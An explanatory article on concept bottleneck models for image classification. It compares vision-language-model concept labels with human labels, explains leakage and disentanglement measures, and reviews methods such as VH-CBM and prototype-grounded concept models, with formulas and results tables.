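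$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_\ell^{\text{pred}} - F_\ell^{\text{true}},\, 0\big), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_\ell^{\text{true}}$$

Here is a case with three concepts and made-up numbers, for a model that tells two sparrows apart.

| Concepts used | F1 from true values | F1 from predicted scores | Gap counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| crested head | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
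| crested head, white throat | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| crested head, white throat, striped chest | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

The counted gaps average 0.183. The true values have an average F1 of 0.667, which leaves $Z = 0.333$, so LEAK is 0.183/0.333, or 0.55. This means the scores close just over half of the distance between the true concepts' F1 and a perfect F1 of 1.

The last row shows a weakness in LEAK. A negative gap counts as zero, so a model whose scores predict the label badly gets a low LEAK regardless of what information its concepts encode. Debole and colleagues warn about this themselves.

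A test of LEAK used artificial data with 16 concepts, four of which determined the label. LEAK was 0.02 when the predicted concepts were random and about 0.001 when they were the true values plus noise. It rose to between 0.58 and 0.96 when every score contained the label plus noise. When the concepts were mixed together, LEAK stayed at about 0.6 as the share of mixing rose from 25% to 100%. LEAK can therefore detect heavy mixing, but it doesn't measure the amount of mixing well.

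Disentanglement comes from DCI, a framework that Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018. A random forest learns to predict each true concept from all the model's scores. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of score $i$ for predicting true concept $j$, and let $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_\ell R_{i\ell}$ be the share of score $i$'s importance that goes to concept $j$. Then

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

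The model's disentanglement is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each score's total importance. A score that helps predict only one concept has $D_i = 1$, and one that helps equally with all of them has $D_i = 0$. If a score's importance is split 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 across three concepts, its $D_i$ is 0.42. $D_i$ doesn't depend on whether a score predicts the right concept, so a "striped chest" score that tracked only white throats would also have $D_i = 1$.

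DCI also penalises a model for connections that exist in the data, such as the one between lipstick and heavy makeup. The oracle impurity score allows for these. It trains the same kind of forest to predict the true concepts from the true concepts, which gives a second importance table $R^{\text{true}}$, and measures how far the two tables differ:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sum_{i,j}\big(R_{ij} - R_{ij}^{\text{true}}\big)^2$$

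A value of zero means that the learned scores are related to the concepts exactly as the true values are. Debole and colleagues describe 1 as complete misalignment, but the formula as printed can give higher values, such as 4 if every score encoded exactly one wrong concept. The reported values are therefore safer for ranking models than for judging how misaligned any one model is.

### How closely the VLMs' labels match human labels

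Before training any CBM, Debole and colleagues compared the VLMs' image labels with human labels. Each cell gives precision and then recall, averaged over the concepts.

| VLM | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The VLMs' labels were worst on Shapes3d, which has the simplest pictures. Five of the 42 concepts apply to each picture (a floor colour, a wall colour, and the object's colour, size and shape), so a "yes" given at random would be right about 12% of the time. LLaVA's precision of 13% is hardly better. Debole and colleagues doubt that the VLMs lack the concepts of red or round, and suggest that the labels are poor because the computer-drawn scenes look too unlike the photographs the models were trained on.

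CLIP's figures somewhat overstate its performance. CLIP gives similarity scores instead of yes/no labels, so the researchers used some of the human labels to fit a conversion for each concept. A developer without such labels couldn't do this.

The high figures for CUB also need careful interpretation. The prompt given in Debole and colleagues' preprint told LLaVA the image's class before asking about a concept. If the comparison used CUB's species-wide labels, LLaVA could match them by knowing what the species looks like, even when the relevant part of the bird was not visible in the photograph.

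Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 is much higher than the roughly 72% that Srivastava and colleagues found when they compared its labels with CUB's. The averaging and the wording of the concepts may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that VLG-CBM searches only for concepts listed for the image's own class. If those lists came from the human labels, the detector had little chance to report a part that the species lacks.

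### What the trained models learned

The table gives the results for the trained models. "Concept accuracy" comes from the comparison, and the ROC AUC column comes from a later paper.

| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept accuracy | ROC AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Standard CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| | LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | 0.17 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
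| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | Standard CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| | LLaVA baseline | 0.95 | 0.51 | – | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
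| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | LLaVA baseline | 0.66 | 0.43 | – | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The two accuracy columns need explaining because Debole and colleagues describe their concept measure as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which chance is 0.5. If so, most of the VLM-guided models would be worse than chance. But Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, tested the same kinds of model and reported much higher ROC AUCs, with nearly identical label F1 and disentanglement. For LaBo on CelebA, they reported a ROC AUC of 0.66, compared with the earlier figure of 0.38.

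Judging from the numbers, the earlier figures are therefore almost certainly a different measure, and the area under the precision-recall curve would fit. Its chance level is the share of images that have the concept, which averages about 22% on CelebA, so 0.38 would be poor but better than guessing. Only Label-free CBM on CUB falls below chance by ROC AUC.

The VLM-guided models' concepts are less accurate than the standard CBM's on every measure and all three datasets. The cleanest comparison is between the standard CBM and the LLaVA baseline, where replacing human labels with LLaVA's cut disentanglement from 0.99 to 0.20 on Shapes3d, from 0.74 to 0.39 on CelebA and from 0.75 to 0.27 on CUB. Label F1 hardly changed on CelebA and CUB, so a developer who checked only the labels would not have noticed the drop in disentanglement on those two datasets.

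Label-free CBM on Shapes3d is the clearest case of a model predicting labels well from poor concepts. Its label F1 of 0.96 is close to the standard CBM's, but its "green object" score also responded to lime objects and to green or lime floors and walls. The random forest could recover little about the object's shape from the model's scores, although the task was to find a pill. An explanation from this model could cite a green object when only the floor is green.

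### Leakage that changes with the dataset

VLG-CBM had the lowest LEAK of the five models on Shapes3d (0.06) but one of the highest on CelebA (0.92). LaBo had a higher LEAK on Shapes3d (0.81) than on CelebA (0.42). On CUB, the standard CBM had the highest LEAK, and every VLM-guided model scored 0.02 or less.

Some of these low values come from the way LEAK works. VLG-CBM's label F1 on Shapes3d was only 0.52, so its scores contained little label information that could leak. On CUB, if every bird of a species shares the same true concept values, those values may already identify the species almost perfectly, leaving predicted scores little room to do better. Label-free CBM's LEAK of 0.01 on CUB therefore does not rule out leakage. Its concept scores ranked images slightly worse than chance, yet the model had a label F1 of 0.68, so the species information in those scores is unlikely to have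 come from the concepts they were named after.

CelebA allows more leakage because the 39 attributes used as concepts, such as "wavy hair" and "eyeglasses", don't determine a person's gender. Every model's scores predicted gender better than the true values did, even with all 39 concepts. The LLaVA baseline's LEAK of 0.99 means linear classifiers could predict gender almost perfectly from its scores, even when they used only the few concepts least related to gender.

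The prompt probably contributed to this result. It named the class, which for CelebA was the person's gender. If this influenced LLaVA's answers about pointy noses or pale skin, the concept predictor had to recognise gender to reproduce them. Leaving the class out of the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

Human labels didn't prevent leakage either. The standard CBM scored 0.41 on CelebA, about the same as LaBo. LaBo leaked a little through every concept, while most of the standard CBM's leakage came from a few concepts, with "big lips" and "bald" leaking the most. "Bald" may leak because few people in the pictures are bald, so the true value is "no" for nearly everyone and reveals little about gender. A graded score can still separate short hair from long hair among people who aren't bald.

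### How the measures relate to one another

Debole and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the measures across all 75 trained models. Concept accuracy rose with disentanglement (0.86) and fell with impurity (−0.76). The paper's abstract says that concept accuracy and quality are not strongly correlated, but given these figures, that can be true only of leakage. A developer who has enough human labels to measure concept accuracy therefore has a fair indication of disentanglement too.

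The 75 models come from 15 combinations of model and dataset, each run five times with nearly identical results. The tiny p-values in the paper, such as $10^{-22}$, overstate the certainty because they are calculated as if the 75 models were separate pieces of evidence.

Label F1 and LEAK also rose together, with a correlation of 0.64 overall and 0.97 on CUB. Debole and colleagues take this as a sign that leakage can raise label accuracy. The earlier experiments with joint training showed that it can, but this correlation adds little support because LEAK is low by construction for models that predict labels badly.

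### Skin lesions and newer VLMs

*Concepts Worth Having*, which is mainly about a hybrid that adds a few human labels, extends the comparison to a medical dataset of about 10,000 skin lesion images. The concepts are seven types of lesion, assigned by an expert, and the task is to predict whether the lesion is malignant. The standard CBM's ROC AUC for the concepts was 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LaBo, 0.56 for Label-free CBM and 0.50, which is chance, for VLG-CBM. The VLMs were almost no substitute for human labels here, even though medicine is a field where those labels are especially expensive.

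The VLMs in these tests are old and small by the standards of late 2026. CLIP dates from 2021. Debole and colleagues ran LLaVA-Phi3 on their own machines, choosing it as a compromise between performance and computation. They expected that larger models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, might give better labels but require much more computation. Newer multimodal models could do far better, especially on Shapes3d, where a person can easily identify every concept. The results are good evidence about CBMs built on CLIP and Grounding DINO, which many developers still use, but weak evidence about how well a current model would label concepts.

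### Concepts learned from other images

Instead of using VLM labels, some developers learn concepts from a separate collection of images that people have already labelled, then apply them to their own images. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied both approaches in June 2026, for CBMs that add concepts to a frozen network. They call a concept predictor "faithful" if it minimises the error against the true concept labels on the task's own images. In this sense, "faithful" describes the predictor's accuracy, not whether an explanation matches what the prediction depended on.

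For concepts learned elsewhere, they adapt a bound from research on transferring models between datasets:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{aux}}$ are the concept predictor's average absolute errors on the task's images and on the auxiliary images it was trained on. The term $\Omega$ accounts for limited data. The term $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single predictor for both sets of images. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible because they assume the concept means the same thing in both sets.

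The remaining term, $\hat{d}$, measures how different the two collections look to the network. It can be estimated from the error rate $\varepsilon$ of a classifier trained to tell which collection an image came from, using $\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. If the classifier can only guess, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\hat{d}$ is 0, so the concepts should transfer well. If it is wrong 5% of the time, $\hat{d}$ is 1.8 and the bound on the error is at least 0.9. The error for yes/no concepts can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees almost nothing.

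$\hat{d}$ is more useful as a warning of concept predictors' errors. Across pairs drawn from four image collections, it correlated above 0.9 with the predictors' actual errors. A developer can compute it without concept labels for the task's images.

### What a learned label predictor conceals

The main test used Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects, such as a red striped square, that vary in shape, colour and texture. The task was to identify which of 36 kinds of object a picture showed. For each concept predictor, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared two label predictors. One was trained on the predicted concepts, as usual. The other was a fixed rule, which gives the right answer whenever the concepts are right but can't adapt to wrong ones.

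| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Labels, learned predictor | Labels, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, unrelated patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
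| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned label predictor was at least 99% accurate in every row, which would lead a developer to think that all eight models worked. The differences show up with the fixed rule, which was right 21% of the time with concepts learned from unrelated patterns and barely beat guessing (about 3%) with Grounding DINO's labels.

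Grounding DINO's row also shows why plain concept accuracy can mislead. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector often missed concepts in these drawings. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that misses many of the ones that are present can still be right 85% of the time.

### Why consistent labelling errors do more harm

The row with random errors did well even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. To explain this, Schmalwasser and colleagues ask when training on a VLM's labels $\tilde{c}$ leads to the same linear concept predictor as training on the true labels $c^*$. Training stops improving the predictor when its remaining errors no longer correlate with any of the network's features $f_j$. The two solutions therefore coincide if

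$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j$$

Suppose the concept is "boat", and one feature is 1 for photographs of lakes and 0 for everything else. If the VLM labels two empty lakes as having boats, the labelling errors on that feature add up to +2, and training pushes the "boat" score up for photographs of lakes. If it labels one empty lake as having a boat and misses a boat on another lake, the errors are +1 and −1, which cancel out.

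Flipping labels at random doesn't strictly meet this condition. Each flip adds 1 where the concept is absent and subtracts 1 where it is present, so the errors correlate with the concept. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the ideal score from 1 to 0.75 for images with the concept and raises it from 0 to 0.25 for the rest. Both scores stay on the correct side of 0.5, which explains why concept accuracy remained at 98%.

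Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the average size of the errors in a VLM's labels and the average correlation between those errors and the network's features. They consider a model unfaithful only if both are high. On Elements, Grounding DINO's errors correlated with particular features, while random errors showed almost no correlation.

The correlation is less convincing as a way to choose a VLM, which is one of its suggested uses. It ranks Grounding DINO best (0.142), CLIP second (0.152) and DINOv3 last (0.155). The fixed rule's accuracy gives the opposite order, at 4%, 54% and 78% respectively. The three correlations are also too close to support a ranking.

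Another of their measures, the cosine similarity between a learned concept direction and the true one, failed more clearly. It was 0.02 for the model trained on randomly flipped labels, meaning the two directions were nearly perpendicular, even though that model identified 98% of the concepts correctly. The size and correlation of the errors also have a practical drawback, because calculating them requires true concept labels for at least some of the task's images.

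## Correcting concepts with a few human labels or visible examples

VLM labels are cheap but often wrong, while human labels for every image are expensive. Contrastive semi-supervised learning and VH-CBM therefore take human labels for some images and extend them to the rest. Prototype-Grounded Concept Models instead show people the image parts the model treats as examples of each concept, so people can correct the wrong ones.

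### Extending labels within a class

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*. They first compared CLIP's similarity scores with human concept labels on CUB, the animal photographs of AwA2, and RIVAL, a photograph collection with 18 simple attributes. The scores supported accurate classification but matched the human labels poorly. On CUB, CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to all of its parts. For one orange bird, CLIP's eight highest-scoring concepts included an orange wing, while the corrected model's included a black wing.

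Their method leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a learned correction to its scores:

$$C(x) = E_I(x) \cdot E_T(T)^\top + \mathrm{LN}\big(E_I^*(x)\big)\, W$$

The first term is CLIP's usual similarity between the image and each phrase in the vocabulary $T$. The second averages CLIP's features for the image patches, $E_I^*(x)$, normalises the average and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$.

Training combines three losses. One penalises wrong class labels. Another penalises disagreement with the human concept labels, and is zero for images that have none. The contrastive loss extends the labels to other images. Each training batch contains two photographs from each of several classes, and if $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the concept scores of two photographs from the same class, the loss is

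$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{m \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_m)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when photographs of one class get similar concept scores and photographs of different classes get dissimilar ones. Once a few Savannah sparrows have human labels, training therefore pulls the scores of the unlabelled ones towards them. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) pursues the same goal by giving each unlabelled image the labels of its nearest labelled neighbours, which requires a search for every batch.

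| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, corrected | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 | 24.4% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| RIVAL | 8 | 58.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| AwA2 | 10 | 49.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |

Concept accuracy rose by an average of 29.95 percentage points over the three datasets. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because always answering "no" on CUB would score far above the reported 24%. That 24% must come from a different measure, perhaps one that checks how many of the highest-scoring concepts are present.

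Labelling only some of the images also saves less work on CUB than on other datasets. Nine photographs per species make up 30% of the training data, and labelling all 312 attributes in them takes about 560,000 yes/no values. For AwA2, the labelled share was only 1.4%.

A more serious concern is that the contrastive loss assumes different classes have different concepts. Suppose two species have identical true concepts, and a batch contains two photographs of one and one of the other. Perfectly aligned scores would be the same for all three birds, giving a loss of 0.69 with $\tau = 0.1$. If training lowers the second species' similarity to the first from 1 to 0.7, the loss drops to 0.05. The loss therefore rewards score differences that don't reflect any difference in the true concepts, which is leakage.

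CUB contains pairs like this. Selvaraj and colleagues found that California gulls and Western gulls have nearly identical human labels, and their corrected model misclassified 27 of 30 California gulls. They added 128 phrases from LaBo's lists to help the model tell the two gulls apart, and to do the same for a similar pair of terns. The model then misclassified only 14 of the California gulls, but the new phrases used CLIP's uncorrected scores, which nobody had checked against human labels.

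The contrastive loss also pushes photographs of the same species towards the same scores. This smooths out random errors, but if a score is meant to describe the picture, a Savannah sparrow photographed from behind should not get the same "striped chest" score as one photographed from the front. Selvaraj and colleagues report that after training, scores varied less within species and differed more between species, and they count both as improvements. They did not measure leakage. Their results are good evidence that a few labels can correct many of CLIP's errors, but weaker evidence that the corrected scores contain only what their names describe.

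### Spreading labels to similar images

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues extend human labels using the similarity between images rather than their classes. Their model, VH-CBM (for "vision-plus-human-guided"), relies on the idea that CLIP may arrange images sensibly in its vector space even when it is wrong about whether an image matches a phrase.

They build the model in five steps:

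1. An image encoder turns every training image into a vector $z$.
2. People label all the concepts in 40 randomly chosen images.
3. For each concept, a Gaussian process uses these labels to predict the concept in other images, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. People label more concepts, mainly those with the most uncertain predictions, and the researchers refit the Gaussian processes. They repeat this five times.
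5. A linear label predictor learns to predict the class from the concept scores of all the training images.

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown value from known values nearby, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them. A function called the kernel determines how strongly two images influence each other. VH-CBM uses

$$K(z_a, z_b) = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_a - z_b \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

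Here $\rho$ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance, and $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts both, starting from $\rho = 1.41$ and $\alpha = 1$. At those starting values, the kernel is 0.78 for two images at distance 1 and 0.10 at distance 3.

In a simplified case, one photograph, which shows a striped chest, is labelled 1. Without this label, the model's estimate is 0 with a variance of 1. If the label has a small noise variance of 0.01, the estimate for a photograph at distance 1 is 0.77 with a variance of 0.40. At distance 3, the estimate is 0.10 with a variance of 0.99, so the label provides almost no information about that photograph.

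Some concepts, such as an object's colour, have several mutually exclusive values. For these concepts, VH-CBM uses one Gaussian process per value and converts their combined scores to probabilities with a softmax, so stronger evidence for red lowers the probability of blue.

### Choosing which concepts to label

The labelling step selects which concepts to label in each image. CelebA has 39 concepts, so labelling 60 images completely would take 2,340 labels. Debole and colleagues draw 95 random images, which give 3,705 image-concept pairs, and request labels for only the 2,340 most uncertain. Drawing the images at random first keeps the labels from clustering in one uncertain region.

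After five rounds, the total number of labels is the same as in 340 fully labelled images. This is 0.71% of the training images for Shapes3d, 1.4% for CelebA, 4.8% for the skin lesions and 7.0% for CUB.

Choosing the uncertain concepts to label had little or no advantage over choosing at random. In the final round, it gave higher concept F1 on all four datasets with CLIP features, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. With DINOv3, a network trained on images alone, random choice was better on three datasets and tied on CUB. The labels also came from the datasets, so the experiments don't show how reliably people would label the concepts the model is least certain about. Selecting by uncertainty would also rarely catch confident errors, such as a "striped chest" score that is high because of grass in the image.

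### How much 340 labelled images improve the concepts

Each cell in the table gives concept F1 and then disentanglement. The VLM-guided column shows the model with the highest concept F1, which is VLG-CBM for CUB and Label-free CBM for the other datasets. (On the skin lesions, all three VLM-guided models tied at 0.42.)

| Dataset | VLM-guided CBM | CBM, 340 images labelled | VH-CBM, CLIP | VH-CBM, DINOv3 | CBM, all images labelled |
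|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 / 0.28 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 / 0.29 | 0.60 / 0.37 | 0.69 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 / 0.05 | 0.56 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.28 | 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
| CUB | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.75 |

The gain is largest on Shapes3d, where VH-CBM reached a concept F1 of 0.91 with labels for fewer than 1% of the images, while the three VLM-guided models scored 0.54 to 0.57. The F1 here averages performance on images with and without the concept, so always answering "no" would score about 0.46. On the skin lesions, where VLM labels had been almost useless, VH-CBM matched a CBM trained on all the labels. That comparison slightly favors VH-CBM because the standard CBM used the smaller ResNet-18.

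On CUB, VH-CBM with CLIP features was only slightly ahead of VLG-CBM in concept F1 (0.82 against 0.79) and behind it in disentanglement. With DINOv3 features, it did better on both measures. DINOv3 has no text encoder, and even with CLIP, the Gaussian processes use only the image vectors, not the concept's name. The VLM therefore supplies a good representation of the image, and each concept's meaning comes entirely from the people who label it.

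On CelebA, this approach reached a disentanglement score of only 0.40 with CLIP and 0.43 with DINOv3. The CBM trained on all the labels reached 0.75, and an ordinary CBM trained on 340 labelled images reached 0.37. The kernel may be part of the reason for the low scores, because it measures the distance between whole image vectors. Two faces that are close overall will tend to get similar "lipstick" scores even if only one of them wears lipstick. More labels could correct this, but a few hundred can't cover many of the possible combinations of 39 attributes.

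Gaussian processes aren't always necessary either. Debole and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier for each concept on the same features and labels. VH-CBM did better in six of eight comparisons, but on CelebA and the skin lesions with DINOv3 features, the linear classifiers matched or beat it. Much of the improvement over other CBMs may therefore come from combining strong image features with any human labels.

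### Whether the uncertainty is useful

A model's concept scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities. Of all the photographs where "striped chest" scores 0.8, about 80% should show a striped chest. Debole and colleagues test this by sorting the predictions by score and keeping a running total of the errors:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (R_j - S_j)$$

where $S_j$ is the score and $R_j$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The calibration error is the range of this total. VH-CBM's was between 0.02 and 0.04 on every dataset, while the VLM-guided models' errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.89.

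LaBo has the highest errors, but its scores are cosine similarities, which are not intended as probabilities. Even the fully labelled CBM has an error of 0.38 on Shapes3d, although it gets almost every concept right. The linear classifiers are a fairer comparison. With CLIP features, their error was 0.02 on Shapes3d and 0.07 on the skin lesions, but 0.28 on CelebA and 0.23 on CUB. VH-CBM's probabilities are therefore an advantage on CelebA and CUB, the two datasets of everyday photographs, where users could use them to decide which concept predictions to check first.

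### Tying concepts to example images

Labels improve the scores without showing people what the scores respond to. Colamonaco and colleagues address this with Prototype-Grounded Concept Models (PGCMs), which derive every concept from a limited set of example image parts called prototypes. To classify an image, a PGCM works as follows:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts and masks everything else. For CelebA, the parts are skin, hair, lips and nose.
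2. An encoder turns each part $x_i$ into a vector $z_i$ and compares it with the vector $e_j$ of every prototype.
3. A softmax converts these similarities to shares, $q_{ij} = e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, e_j)} / \sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, e_k)}$.
4. Each prototype $j$ has a probability $\pi_{jl}$ for every concept $l$. The part's probability for that concept is the weighted average $\sum_j q_{ij}\,\pi_{jl}$.
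5. The model rounds the probabilities to yes or no, which stops their exact values from leaking, and passes the answers to the label predictor.

Suppose the part is a bird's chest and the model has three prototypes. The numbers are made up.

| Prototype | Similarity | Share | Probability of "striped" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| streaked chest | 4 | 87% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| plain white chest | 2 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
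| mottled wing | 0 | 2% | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.84, so the model answers "yes", and the user can see that it did so mainly because of the streaked chest.

Training rewards correct concepts and class labels, as in an ordinary CBM, and prototypes that resemble the image parts assigned to them. Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest real image part from the training data. It also computes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can contain only information that is in the picture.

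The result is a concept alignment table, which shows each prototype's picture next to its concepts. One row for CelebA shows a patch of hair labelled "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". Users can also look up a single concept and see all its prototypes. The examples for "brown hair" have different hairstyles, which suggests that the concept doesn't depend on style.

### Correcting the table

If a row is wrong, a person can relabel the prototype, delete it or add a new one. Colamonaco and colleagues tested relabelling and deleting on pictures of paired coloured digits, where the concepts include the digits and the task is to add them. They deliberately mislabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training data, so some prototypes had the wrong digit as their concept. Deleting these prototypes raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling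 them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

One such correction affects every future image that matches the prototype, whereas an ordinary intervention affects a single prediction. A person can still correct a single prediction, for example by saying that a chest is striped. The model can then rule out all prototypes without stripes, which may also change its predictions about colour or shape. This was more effective than correcting one concept at a time on the digits and CUB, but slightly less effective on CelebA, where the concepts depend less on one another.

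PGCMs lose little accuracy. On the digits, they were as accurate as an ordinary CBM. On CelebA, their concept accuracy was 78.5% compared with the CBM's 81.3%, and their task accuracy was 83.0% compared with 84.0%. But they need concept labels for all the training images and a way of cutting out the parts. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that a VLM could supply the concept labels. The table might then help people find the VLM's mistakes, though they didn't test this.

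### What a viewer can still misread

Colamonaco and colleagues say that the table makes alignment verifiable, because a concept such as "red" is active exactly when part of the image looks like one of its prototypes. But the model measures this resemblance by distances between vectors, which can differ from how similar the two look to a viewer.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues studied this problem in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). They examined ProtoPNet, an earlier network that classifies images by comparing their parts with prototypes but has no named concepts. One prototype showed part of a white pelican, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the white neck, the colour of the beak or its shape mattered. The model matched another prototype, from a green bird called the spotted catbird, to a patch of a different colour with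 a similar dotted texture, though a viewer would probably expect it to match other green birds.

They found the reason by changing one property of the test image at a time, such as its hue or texture, and measuring how much the similarity to the prototype fell. If changing the hue lowers the similarity from 3.0 to 2.9 and blurring the texture lowers it from 3.0 to 1.2, the match depends mostly on texture. This test could supplement a PGCM's table, which shows the example but not the property that makes other images match it.

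Showing several examples also helps. In cases from *This Looks Like Those* (2023), a single ProtoPNet image left it unclear whether the model had matched the background or a barely visible yellow crown, while a group of images pointed to one texture or colour. A PGCM often shows several prototypes for one concept, but each is a separate reason to mark the concept as present. If every striped example is also brown, the viewer can't tell from the table whether a grey striped chest would count.

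A PGCM's prototypes also carry several concepts at once. A patch of hair that matches the example above gets "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair" together, even if the match depends only on the colour. Other prototypes can outweigh this one only if the model has learned suitable ones. The table lists each prototype's concepts but doesn't show which part of the picture supports which concept, so a concept can break the no-mixing condition even when every row is correctly labelled.

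The formula creates another problem, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities. In the example with the bird's chest, similarities of −5, −7 and −9 would give the same shares as 4, 2 and 0. An image part that resembles none of the prototypes therefore still gets the concepts of the closest one, even though the definition requires it to look like one of the examples in the table.

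*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) reports that prototypes in some part-prototype networks pointed to irrelevant background. Drawing a rectangle around the region a prototype pointed to could hide this by including part of the object. A PGCM addresses this fault by masking everything outside a segmented region, so those pixels can't affect the concepts directly. They can still affect where the segmentation network draws the region, and any background inside it can still affect the concepts.

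The CUB experiment gives users less to inspect. Colamonaco and colleagues skipped the segmentation and used a network already trained to recognise the species to represent each whole photograph as a vector, then trained the PGCM on those vectors. A user could look up the photograph behind each prototype but would see a whole bird, and could not tell whether "striped chest" depended on the chest. The evidence for inspectable parts therefore comes from faces, digits and computer-drawn objects.

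### Testing whether people understand prototypes

Colamonaco and colleagues judged the tables themselves and did not test them on users. Studies of older prototype networks suggest that such tests matter. In a study reported in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people rated prototypes from photographs of everyday categories. They found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes completely useful for identifying the class, and 20% of those from ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. *This looks like what?* (2025) shows a bird that ProtoTree scored as 0.960 to 0.993 similar to prototypes that may look quite different to a person, and describes the gap between human and model similarity as unresolved.

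These networks learned prototypes without concept labels, so PGCMs may well do better. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) includes a suitable test, in which people see several image patches that closely match a prototype and one that doesn't, and try to find the odd one out. If they can't, they don't recognize the similarity that the model uses to group the patches. A prototype that fails this test could be split, which is one of the remedies in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), a method for adjusting prototypes to individual users.

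### What each method needs from people

| Method | What people provide | Errors it can expose or correct | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | labels for 8 to 10 images per class | concepts that CLIP often gets wrong, such as the colour of a bird's wing | scores that depend on the class |
| VH-CBM | as many labels as 340 complete images need | wrong or uncertain concept predictions | confident errors, and attributes that tend to occur together |
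| PGCM | labels for all training images, and a check of the prototypes | prototypes with wrong labels or irrelevant content | the property that makes an image match a prototype |

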